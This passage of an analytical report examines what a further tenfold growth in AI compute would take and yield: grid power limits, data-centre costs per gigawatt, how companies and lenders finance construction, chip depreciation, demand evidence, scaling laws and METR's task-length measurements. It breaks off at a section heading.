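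Using this spare capacity is harder in practice. The Duke calculation covers whole regions, and a region can have spare generating capacity while the power line to a particular site is full. Existing plants would also have to run for more hours, leaving less time for maintenance. Unless grid operators are certain that a data centre will cut its load when they ask, they must still build for its full demand. Ostrovsky says that data centres would already be flexible if it were easy. The IEA recommends offering faster connections to data centres that accept occasional cuts.

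### Whether buyers can pay their way round the shortage

The argument that power will limit AI is mostly about how long it takes to add supply. Patel expects companies to add 50 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2027. If half of that is in the US, it would use a large part of the several dozen gigawatts of generation the country has recently added in a year, and much of that new generation is solar, which produces nothing at night. New transmission lines take longer to build than new power plants. The IEA says bottlenecks have made its faster near-term scenarios less likely, despite the boom in investment.

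In December 2025, Ho, Edelman and colleagues disagreed in Epoch AI's newsletter, arguing that power was "less of a bottleneck than you think". Their main reason, which Ostrovsky also gives, is that electricity costs little compared with chips. The table compares the annual electricity bill for a one-gigawatt data centre with the $10–15 billion a year that its computing rents for. At 70% load, the data centre uses 6.1 terawatt-hours a year.

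| Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly electricity bill | Bill as a share of the rent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $0.3 billion | 2–3% |
| 10 cents | $0.6 billion | 4–6% |
| 20 cents | $1.2 billion | 8–12% |

OpenAI's figures give a similar result. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, averaging about 1.1. At 70% load and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would have cost about $0.7 billion, or 4% of its $16.3 billion bill for cloud compute.

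A developer can pay a lot to save time. If on-site generation doubled the price of electricity from 10 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt site would cost an extra $0.6 billion a year to run. Opening three months earlier would bring in $2.5–3.75 billion in rent, enough to cover the extra cost for four to six years. Building the power plant would add about a tenth to the cost of a site like New Carlisle, assuming generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt and the developer installs 70% more capacity than the site needs. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for self-supplied gas power was higher, at 20–40% of hardware costs, but even that wouldn't stop a very profitable project.

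AI companies can still outbid other buyers for turbines and transformers, though higher prices can't supply equipment that hasn't been built. They have much more room to do this than they do with chips, and can no longer do it for high-bandwidth memory. Data centres of all kinds accounted for about 8% of the growth in world electricity use in 2025, and AI for only part of that. In the US, Smith and colleagues' figures imply that data centres will account for a third of all growth in electricity use between 2024 and 2030.

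The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Epoch AI. TSMC's customers told it that chips, not power, were limiting them, and developers seem to be finding power for tens of gigawatts of new capacity this year, though that may not last. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use about 340 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025, which at 70% load means adding about 55 gigawatts in five years. Patel expects companies to add 80 gigawatts in 2026 and 2027 alone. These forecasts are too far apart to both be right unless they count different things.

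Chips waiting for power would be the clearest sign that the IEA is right. Epoch AI estimates that about a fifth of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 wasn't running yet, but fast-growing sales and a three-month installation time would normally produce a gap of that size even without a power shortage. If the gap widened while sales slowed, a power shortage would be the most likely cause.

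### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX and Google have both proposed putting AI data centres in space, where solar panels can generate power almost continuously and developers don't have to wait for a grid connection. But a satellite has no surrounding air or water to carry heat away, so it must radiate all its waste heat. A radiator panel at 60°C gives off about 1.2 kilowatts per square metre from its two sides. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, along with about 3 square kilometres of solar panels.

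The savings are also small, because electricity costs so little compared with chips. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt data centre on the ground spends about $3 billion on electricity in five years. An orbital version would weigh 10,000 tonnes even if its panels, radiators and chips together weighed only 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would be very light. Launching it would have to cost less than about $300 a kilogram for the electricity savings to cover the launch, and list prices are still well over $1,000. The chips would be hard to repair, and radiation would cause errors in them. Orbit makes sense only if developers can't get power on the ground even at several times today's price, and it wouldn't help with a shortage of chips.

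## What the next tenfold increase costs and who can pay for it

Nine of the largest cloud companies are on course to spend just under $1 trillion on data centres and other lasting assets in 2026. Making ten times as much AI compute a year would cost about $3.5 trillion a year if the amount of compute a dollar buys grows 1.4 times each year for three years, or $9.6 trillion if that amount stays the same. The big American companies' own cash barely covers what they spend now, so lenders and shareholders would have to provide much of the rest. They have been willing so far, partly because demand for AI is growing fast, though nobody has financed anything this large.

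### What one gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a US campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. He starts with a 200-megawatt campus of Nvidia GB300 racks. Cooling and electrical losses take about a sixth of the power, which leaves 167 megawatts for computing equipment. Each rack draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can run roughly 1,170 of them. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion. Networking, storage and other equipment bring the cost of computing hardware to $5.6 billion. The building costs another $2.2 billion, and substations and the grid connection cost $0.4 billion. The total is $8.2 billion for 200 megawatts, or $41 billion for a gigawatt.

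Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, costs more. Foxconn, which assembles the racks, expects a gigawatt to cost up to $47 billion, with 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Morgan Stanley estimates less, $7.8 million a rack (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*). The 72 GPUs, at $55,000 each, make up about half of that rack price, and memory about a quarter. The table applies Morgan Stanley's split to Foxconn's total.

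| Part of a one-gigawatt campus | Nvidia GB300 | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | $23 billion | $32 billion (GPUs about $16 billion, memory about $8 billion) |
| Everything else | $18 billion (networking and storage $5 billion, building $11 billion, grid connection $2 billion) | $15 billion |
| Total | $41 billion | $47 billion |

Much of the spending on a data center's building goes to machinery. The brokerage Bernstein estimated in 2025 that mechanical and electrical systems take close to a third of total spending, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers for 5%, batteries and other backup supplies for 4%, and cooling for 4%.

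Bernstein estimated that the factories making the logic chips for Nvidia's GB200 receive $1.1 billion in revenue per gigawatt, only 2.5–3% of the total price. A large part of that price is the chip designer's profit, so stronger competition could make compute cheaper even if the technology stayed the same.

### Why published totals differ

Epoch AI has put the cost of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* page, updated in October 2026, gives $39.3 billion for 1.037 gigawatts, or $38 billion per gigawatt. The site appears to have become more expensive and slightly smaller.

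The site grew between March and October. The $35 billion matches the 16 buildings open in March, and the 1.1 gigawatts is the power of the whole facility. The October figures include two more buildings but count only the power of the computing equipment. In March, that equipment accounted for 910 megawatts and the site had cost $34.5 billion, which is also $38 billion per gigawatt.

The cost per gigawatt is almost the same at every stage on Epoch AI's timeline, from the first seven buildings in June 2025 to the 14 it expects to open in 2028. Epoch AI therefore seems to multiply the site's capacity by a standard cost per gigawatt. The $35 billion is a reasonable estimate of what such a site should cost, but it is little evidence of what Amazon paid.

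Other estimates also depend on whether they use server power or total facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Per gigawatt of total facility power, the full cost is closer to $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion is per gigawatt of total facility power, which is equivalent to about $49 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

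His figure is still well above the one for New Carlisle, probably in part because Amazon designs its own Trainium2 chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on them. Prices have also risen since 2025, especially for memory. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost at as much as $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. For a new site with Nvidia's chips, $40–50 billion per gigawatt of facility power is a sensible range in 2026, and a site that generates its own power would cost more.

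### How much companies are spending

In October 2026, TrendForce estimated nine cloud companies' capital expenditure for the year at $957 billion, 106% more than in 2025. It expected spending to grow another 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the companies' own guidance for 2026 and got $720–740 billion.

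Fitzgerald covers only Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. TrendForce also includes Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which probably explains most of the more than $200 billion difference between their figures. Van Nieuwerburgh projects over $800 billion for Fitzgerald's four companies plus Oracle. If he and TrendForce count spending the same way, that would leave up to about $150 billion for the four Chinese companies.

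Companies' capital expenditure may not include all the data centres built for them, because they lease some. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost a total of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying for the remaining 80%, so about $33 billion of construction for Meta won't appear in its capital expenditure. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether Meta's 20% will appear there either.

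Some of the $957 billion also has nothing to do with AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion, with the rest going to retail and other businesses. TrendForce's forecast of $479 billion in AI server sales in 2026 gives a rough idea of the AI part. In Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown, racks make up 57% of the cost of an AI campus, and all computing hardware makes up 68%. Depending on how much networking TrendForce counts as part of a server, its forecast suggests that the world is spending $700–840 billion on AI data centres this year. The nine companies don't buy every AI server, so their AI spending must be somewhat lower.

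Higher prices account for much of the growth. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only about 36%, so the average server would cost about 41% more. Buyers will get more computing per server, because a Vera Rubin rack is much faster than a GB300 rack. But TrendForce also attributes the price increase to shortages, especially of memory, and its figures don't show how much comes from each. Some suppliers now want payment in advance, which adds to this year's spending before any equipment arrives.

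### What a tenfold increase would cost

At constant prices, ten times the compute would cost ten times as much, about $9.6 trillion a year. But chips usually deliver more performance per dollar over time. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database* reports Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by 37% a year, close to the factor of 1.4 that Nesov used. At 1.4 a year, performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 2.74 in three years, so ten times the compute would then cost 10 ÷ 2.74, or about 3.6 times today's spending.

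The table counts all $957 billion as AI spending and uses a world output of about $125 trillion a year. If AI accounts for only $700 billion, every dollar figure falls by about a quarter.

| Yearly improvement in compute per dollar | Yearly spending needed after three years | Share of today's world output | Growth in spending needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.6 trillion | 7.7% | 115% |
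| 1.2× | $5.5 trillion | 4.4% | 80% |
| 1.4× | $3.5 trillion | 2.8% | 54% |

TrendForce forecasts that spending will grow 60% in 2027. That is enough for the cheapest case, but spending would then have to grow about 50% a year for two more years.

The middle row may be closer to recent experience. The nine companies' capital expenditure is growing about 2.1-fold this year, and the AI compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that compute per dollar is improving only about 1.2-fold a year. The comparison is rough, because companies pay for land, buildings and some components long before the chips start running, but it fits with rising memory prices and Foxconn's higher cost per gigawatt.

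These sums are for the whole industry. One developer can make its largest training run ten times bigger for far less, since the next generation of runs should cost $1–10 billion each. But in April 2025, Pilz and colleagues projected that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware. At Foxconn's prices, the racks alone would cost about $290 billion.

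Past investment booms were smaller relative to the economy. US railway investment averaged 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890, and telecoms and fibre averaged 1.10% from 1996 to 2003, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). He warns that the estimates use different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock. In a March draft, he had put railways at about 2.4%, telecoms at 0.8%, electrification at 1.1% and the interstate highways at 1.6%.

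AI spending is under 1% of world output today, but much of it is concentrated in the US. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put this year's spending by the biggest US technology companies at $670 billion, about 2% of US GDP. Epoch AI found that investment in computing infrastructure within the US had doubled as a share of GDP, to 1.4%, by the first quarter of 2026.

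American companies account for about four-fifths of TrendForce's total. If they kept that share of a $3.5 trillion world total, they would spend about $2.8 trillion a year, or 8% of today's US GDP. That is more than three times what the country put into railways.

Van Nieuwerburgh's own scenario is much smaller. From 2025 to 2032, he expects companies to invest $10.3 trillion in the US, or about $1.3 trillion a year, and to finish 183 gigawatts of new capacity. Another 117 gigawatts would open later, and 227 gigawatts of planned projects would never open.

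### Paying from cash and share sales

The largest cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but that is ending. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion a year. In the latest quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

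Google's free cash flow was –$9.1 billion for the quarter, although a European fine and inventory of TPU systems for sale lowered it. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to –$42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

The four companies' operations generated about $700 billion in cash over the past year, by a rough calculation from Fitzgerald's figures. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Unless their cash flow grows substantially by then, they will need about $300 billion from outside. If the world's spending reached $3.5 trillion, these four could pay for less than half of it even if their cash flow doubled.

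They will also find it hard to cut back quickly. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations such as leases that hadn't started. The purchase commitments alone are more than four times its capital budget for the year, though they run over several years and also cover energy and inventory.

Companies can sell shares instead of borrowing. Alphabet, Google's parent, priced a share offering of $84.75 billion in June, according to vedanjanam's newsletter *Financed Like Utilities*. On 19 November, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost per gigawatt, that is enough to build two gigawatts. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45%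 above it by 4 December, according to Fortune.

Investors punish companies when spending rises faster than profits. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, wiping out $500 billion of market value, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum also cites worries about slower growth in Google's search business, so capital spending wasn't the only reason. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results, and Microsoft's rose about 4%. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between companies that can still fund themselves and rivals that must turn to capital markets.

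OpenAI depends on outside money more than the cloud companies do. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and its annualised revenue had only just passed $25 billion in February. In December, Fortune covered reports that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating. If that continues, OpenAI will have to raise more money, slow its purchases or find partners to take on more of the risk.

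### Borrowing against future rent

A developer can get chips and data centres without buying them, as Anthropic has in recent deals. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. The arrangement works like this:

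1. A company set up for the deal borrows from investors, led by funds that Apollo manages.
2. It buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

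The investors lend the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend far more than the equipment could secure. They charge 5.75% on the largest part, which Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The lenders of that $4.5 billion also get their money back last, so Broadcom's backing explains only part of the difference in rates.

Five more companies together borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and sublet them to Anthropic, and Google will cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt comes to $10.6 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $11 billion for the building, although his is per gigawatt of total facility power.

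Investors were willing to lend based on an AI company's future revenue, but most wanted a guarantee from an older and richer company, and such guarantees may be hard to expand. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by the end of 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, that would take about $690 billion. If Broadcom backed the same proportion as in the first deal, it would be responsible for about $600 billion.

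The hyperscalers use similar arrangements. Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion project in Louisiana to outside investors and will rent the data centre. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) says investors price the $27 billion Hyperion bond more like US government debt than like a bet on AI, because Meta is such a reliable tenant. Deals like this have also reduced earlier worries that too many data-centre loans would fall due at once.

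Van Nieuwerburgh is less comfortable with this financing. Hyperscalers mostly buy the computing hardware with their own money, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power equipment. Debt therefore often covers 70–80% of the cost of those buildings, even when the companies renting them have little debt themselves. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, many of these loans would become hard to repay at the same time, because they depend on the same few tenants.

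Lenders would also have to provide far more than they have planned for. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the hyperscalers' additional computing would cost roughly $2.9 trillion over the four years to 2028, with more than half the money coming from outside the companies. It expected private credit funds, which lend outside the banks and the bond market, to supply about $800 billion. After a tenfold increase in compute, the industry would need $3.5 trillion a year.

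### How long chips keep their value

A data-centre building lasts for decades, but the chips inside may be out of date within a few years. Servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure, and Google writes them off over six years.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs a hyperscaler about $8.5 billion a year. It spreads the price of each purchase, plus a return for investors, into equal yearly payments over the life of the equipment. Each dollar spent on servers and networking adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, and each dollar spent on the building adds 13 cents. Electricity is a small part of the total, though Foxconn expects it to cost $1.3 billion a year.

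| How long the computing equipment lasts | Yearly cost of one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion |
| Epoch AI's main estimate | $8.5 billion |
| 7 years | $7 billion |

Dylan Patel puts the price of renting a gigawatt at $10–15 billion a year. At the main estimate, an owner makes a good profit. If the chips lose their value after three years, much of that profit disappears, and an owner charging $10 billion a year loses money.

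Current rental prices suggest that this isn't happening yet. Huang says a gigawatt can earn $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that price in the builders' own disclosures, but only for deals lasting three to six months. Contracts for five years or more earn roughly $10–20 billion a year per gigawatt. Customers will pay high prices for compute now, but they don't expect it to stay so scarce.

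Old chips remain useful after better ones arrive. If the rent on a gigawatt of chips fell from $12 billion to $2 billion a year, it would still more than cover the electricity, so the owner would keep them running. But the owner might never earn back what the chips cost. A shortage of power could lead owners to replace old chips sooner, because newer ones would do much more computing with the same grid connection.

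Lenders face the same problem. PREA Quarterly warns that some GPUs are losing value faster than their leases run down. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites for Anthropic, Fluidstack's first lease on the building lasts ten years, while Anthropic's lease on the TPUs lasts five. So somebody will probably have to pay for a second set of chips before the building lease ends.

PREA Quarterly also points to circular financing, in which growth is the security for financing more growth. Broadcom and Google take on risk so that Anthropic can lease TPUs, and both earn more when it does. This works well while Anthropic's revenue is rising, but if it fell, Anthropic's suppliers could lose sales and have to honour their guarantees at the same time.

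### Evidence of demand

Customers are buying about as much computing as the cloud companies can provide. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft cut its capital budget for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

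Server makers also have many unfilled orders. Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in the quarter to the end of July and took $60.9 billion of new orders. Its backlog reached $95 billion, nearly six quarters of sales at that rate. AI server revenue had doubled in a year, mainly because Dell sold more machines, though prices also rose.

Anthropic grew fastest among the AI developers. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. It didn't have enough capacity to serve all its customers, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Axios also describes the risk of buying too much capacity. Developers often have to buy it before they know how many customers they will have, and unused capacity cuts into their margins.

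Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure whether demand for model output was growing faster than supply. The researchers calculated how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of all AI compute, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model. A model first processes the whole prompt, which depends mostly on how fast the chips calculate, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which depends mostly on how fast they read memory. After correcting their estimates with 111 real test runs, the researchers found that the amount of text the chips could produce varied enormously with prompt length.

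| Length of prompt | Output the chips could produce |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, for general use | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents | 6 billion tokens a second |
| 128,000 tokens, for long coding sessions | 500 million tokens a second |

The demand estimate is based on software engineers, who are among the heaviest users. It assumes that every engineer in the world who uses AI daily would use as much as engineers at Apple and Meta reportedly do. That gives between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could meet this demand with short prompts but might not with the longest ones.

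The researchers expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens that Google and other companies process, in both prompts and answers, had been growing about tenfold a year. If demand was 4 billion tokens a second and both trends continued, demand would overtake supply in about a year and a half, even if supply started at the largest figure, 20 billion.

This is decent evidence that the new chips will be used, but weak evidence that the revenue will cover their cost. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens came from small, cheap models or from free services such as Google's search summaries. Better software also lets small models do what only large ones could do a year earlier. The engineers at Apple and Meta don't pay for their own tokens, so their usage is a poor guide to what a typical employer would buy.

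Supply may also grow faster than the May estimate, since capacity for agentic inference recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. But the number of tokens grew more than twice as fast.

Revenue is a better guide than tokens to what the industry can afford. In the cheapest case, spending would have to grow 54% a year for three years, and by Cahn's method, continuing to invest $3.5 trillion a year would require about $7 trillion in yearly revenue. Google Cloud is growing faster than 54% a year and Azure slightly slower. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes its cloud business could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years.

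## How much capability a tenfold increase in compute buys

The gain from ten times more compute depends on the measure of capability and how the compute is used. Ten times more compute for initial training cuts a model's error in predicting text by 4–11%, depending on the formula. On a school maths contest, ten times more reinforcement learning raised the scores of OpenAI's models by about 15 percentage points, and ten times more reasoning per answer raised them by about 30. The length of task that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, but compute is only one of the causes.

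### What the scaling laws predict

OpenAI's 2020 scaling law relates a model's error to the compute used to train it:

**error = constant × compute^–0.05**

Error here means the test loss from Ord's example. It is the average of –ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 to 1 in 20.

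The constant cancels out when one compares two training runs, so ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^–0.05, or 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the error takes Ord's millionfold increase in compute, because x^–0.05 = 0.5 when x is 2^20. That figure is very sensitive to the exponent. Halving the error would take about 100,000 times the compute if the exponent were 0.06, and more than 30 million times if it were 0.04.

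In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a different law, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test it:

**error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. No amount of compute can remove the 1.69 of error, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

The new law also changed how developers divided their compute between model size and data. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts that the 2020 work recommended enlarging the model faster than the data, while the 2022 work found that the two should grow at the same pace. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so by the 2022 rule a developer with ten times the compute should make each about 3.2 times larger.

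Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion word fragments, which gives an error of about 1.94. Ten times the compute would cut that by only 4%, to 1.86. But developers can reduce only the part of the error above 1.69, and that part would shrink by about 30%.

Both laws are now mainly of historical interest because they describe only the initial training on text, and much of the recent improvement in AI models came from what developers do afterwards.

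Even for initial training, prediction error is a poor guide to usefulness because it counts every word fragment equally, though one wrong sign can ruin a calculation and a bad guess at a stranger's name does no harm. Suppose 1% of the fragments decide whether an answer is right, and the prediction error on them is 3, compared with an average of 1.9 over all text. Halving the error on those fragments would make the model much more reliable but would lower the average by less than 1%.

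Prediction error is still useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show how much better one model will be than another at a job. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower error after initial training consistently did better after reinforcement learning too. This link was stronger after a lot of reinforcement learning than before any.

### Small gains over long tasks

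Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests hide the value of small improvements. As in the earlier example of a 100-step job, they assume that any mistake ruins the task, so a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to the success rate one wants, s, and solving for t gives the longest task the model can manage:

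**task length = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)**

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes half of 69-step tasks, and at 99.9% it completes half of 693-step tasks. When mistakes are rare, the length of task it completes half the time is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Halving it twice, from 1% to 0.25%, raises the model's score on a test of single steps by only 0.75 percentage points, but lets it handle tasks four times as long.

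To test this, the researchers designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from –99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first.

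All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for more turns, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink. Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law to these results because neither model family had more than four sizes.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on, which breaks the formula's assumption that p stays constant. One cause was their own earlier mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of previous turns, the more errors the models made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long record well if it was correct, but still made more errors if it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by mistakes in the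 record.

The researchers then measured how many numbers leading models of 2025 could add in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every addition carried the same independent risk of error, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900, so both would have scored nearly 100% on a short test.

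This is good evidence that models with similar scores on short tasks can differ greatly on long ones, but much weaker evidence about the return on compute. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train GPT-5, and some of the largest differences came from changes in method. For example, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add more than six numbers at once without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it, could carry out more than 100 steps.

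Sinha and colleagues also say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. A real task may have several correct routes, and the number of steps depends on which route the model takes.

### How fast step errors would have to fall

By the same formula, if step errors fell only as fast as prediction error in the 2020 law, ten times the compute would cut them by 11% and let a model complete tasks 12% longer (1 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 1.12). A model that could manage 69 steps would manage 77, and doubling the length would take about a million times the compute. If step errors instead fell as fast as the reducible part of the error in the Chinchilla law, ten times the compute would make tasks about 40% longer.

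Neither gain would justify a model that costs six to ten times as much to train, unless slightly longer tasks were worth far more money. For ten times the compute to make tasks ten times longer, the error rate per step would have to fall tenfold, which requires an exponent of 1 instead of 0.05.

There are reasons to expect step errors to fall faster than prediction error. A model can learn to notice and repair its mistakes, which the formula doesn't allow for. If a model gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error uncorrected, so it can manage about 690 steps instead of 69. Programming tools make errors easier to catch, since a model can run its code and see whether it works. Developers can also train models directly on whether they finish the task, instead of how well they predict text.

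Checking whether step errors fall fast enough requires results from real tasks, and the longest record of those comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates this time for every task, then fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

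*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

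Growth was slower before 2023. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196.5 days over the full record since 2019, and at 130.8 days for models released since 2023.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the range was wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks, and because researchers had often guessed how long the longest ones would take a person. METR has since added harder tasks.

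ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

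Some tenfold increases in the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier stretch before reaching the one-hour horizon of March 2025, which makes some of the growth up to then less impressive but can't explain the growth since.

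A 50% chance of success is also too low for many jobs. Under Sinha and colleagues' formula, a model that completes 27-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete tasks of about 9 hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time. All three task lengths would still double at the same rate, but models would become useful later for jobs that need higher reliability.

The horizons may be much shorter in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The real horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, based on his numbers. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew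 far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because some of the tasks staff give to AI may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. At 50% success the gap looks smaller. The OpenAI report he used estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier, in March. That is a large improvement, and it suggests a horizon of a few hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

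Part of the difference comes from the kind of task. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, when Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI ability, the three that had sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

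### Why the trend can't give the return on compute

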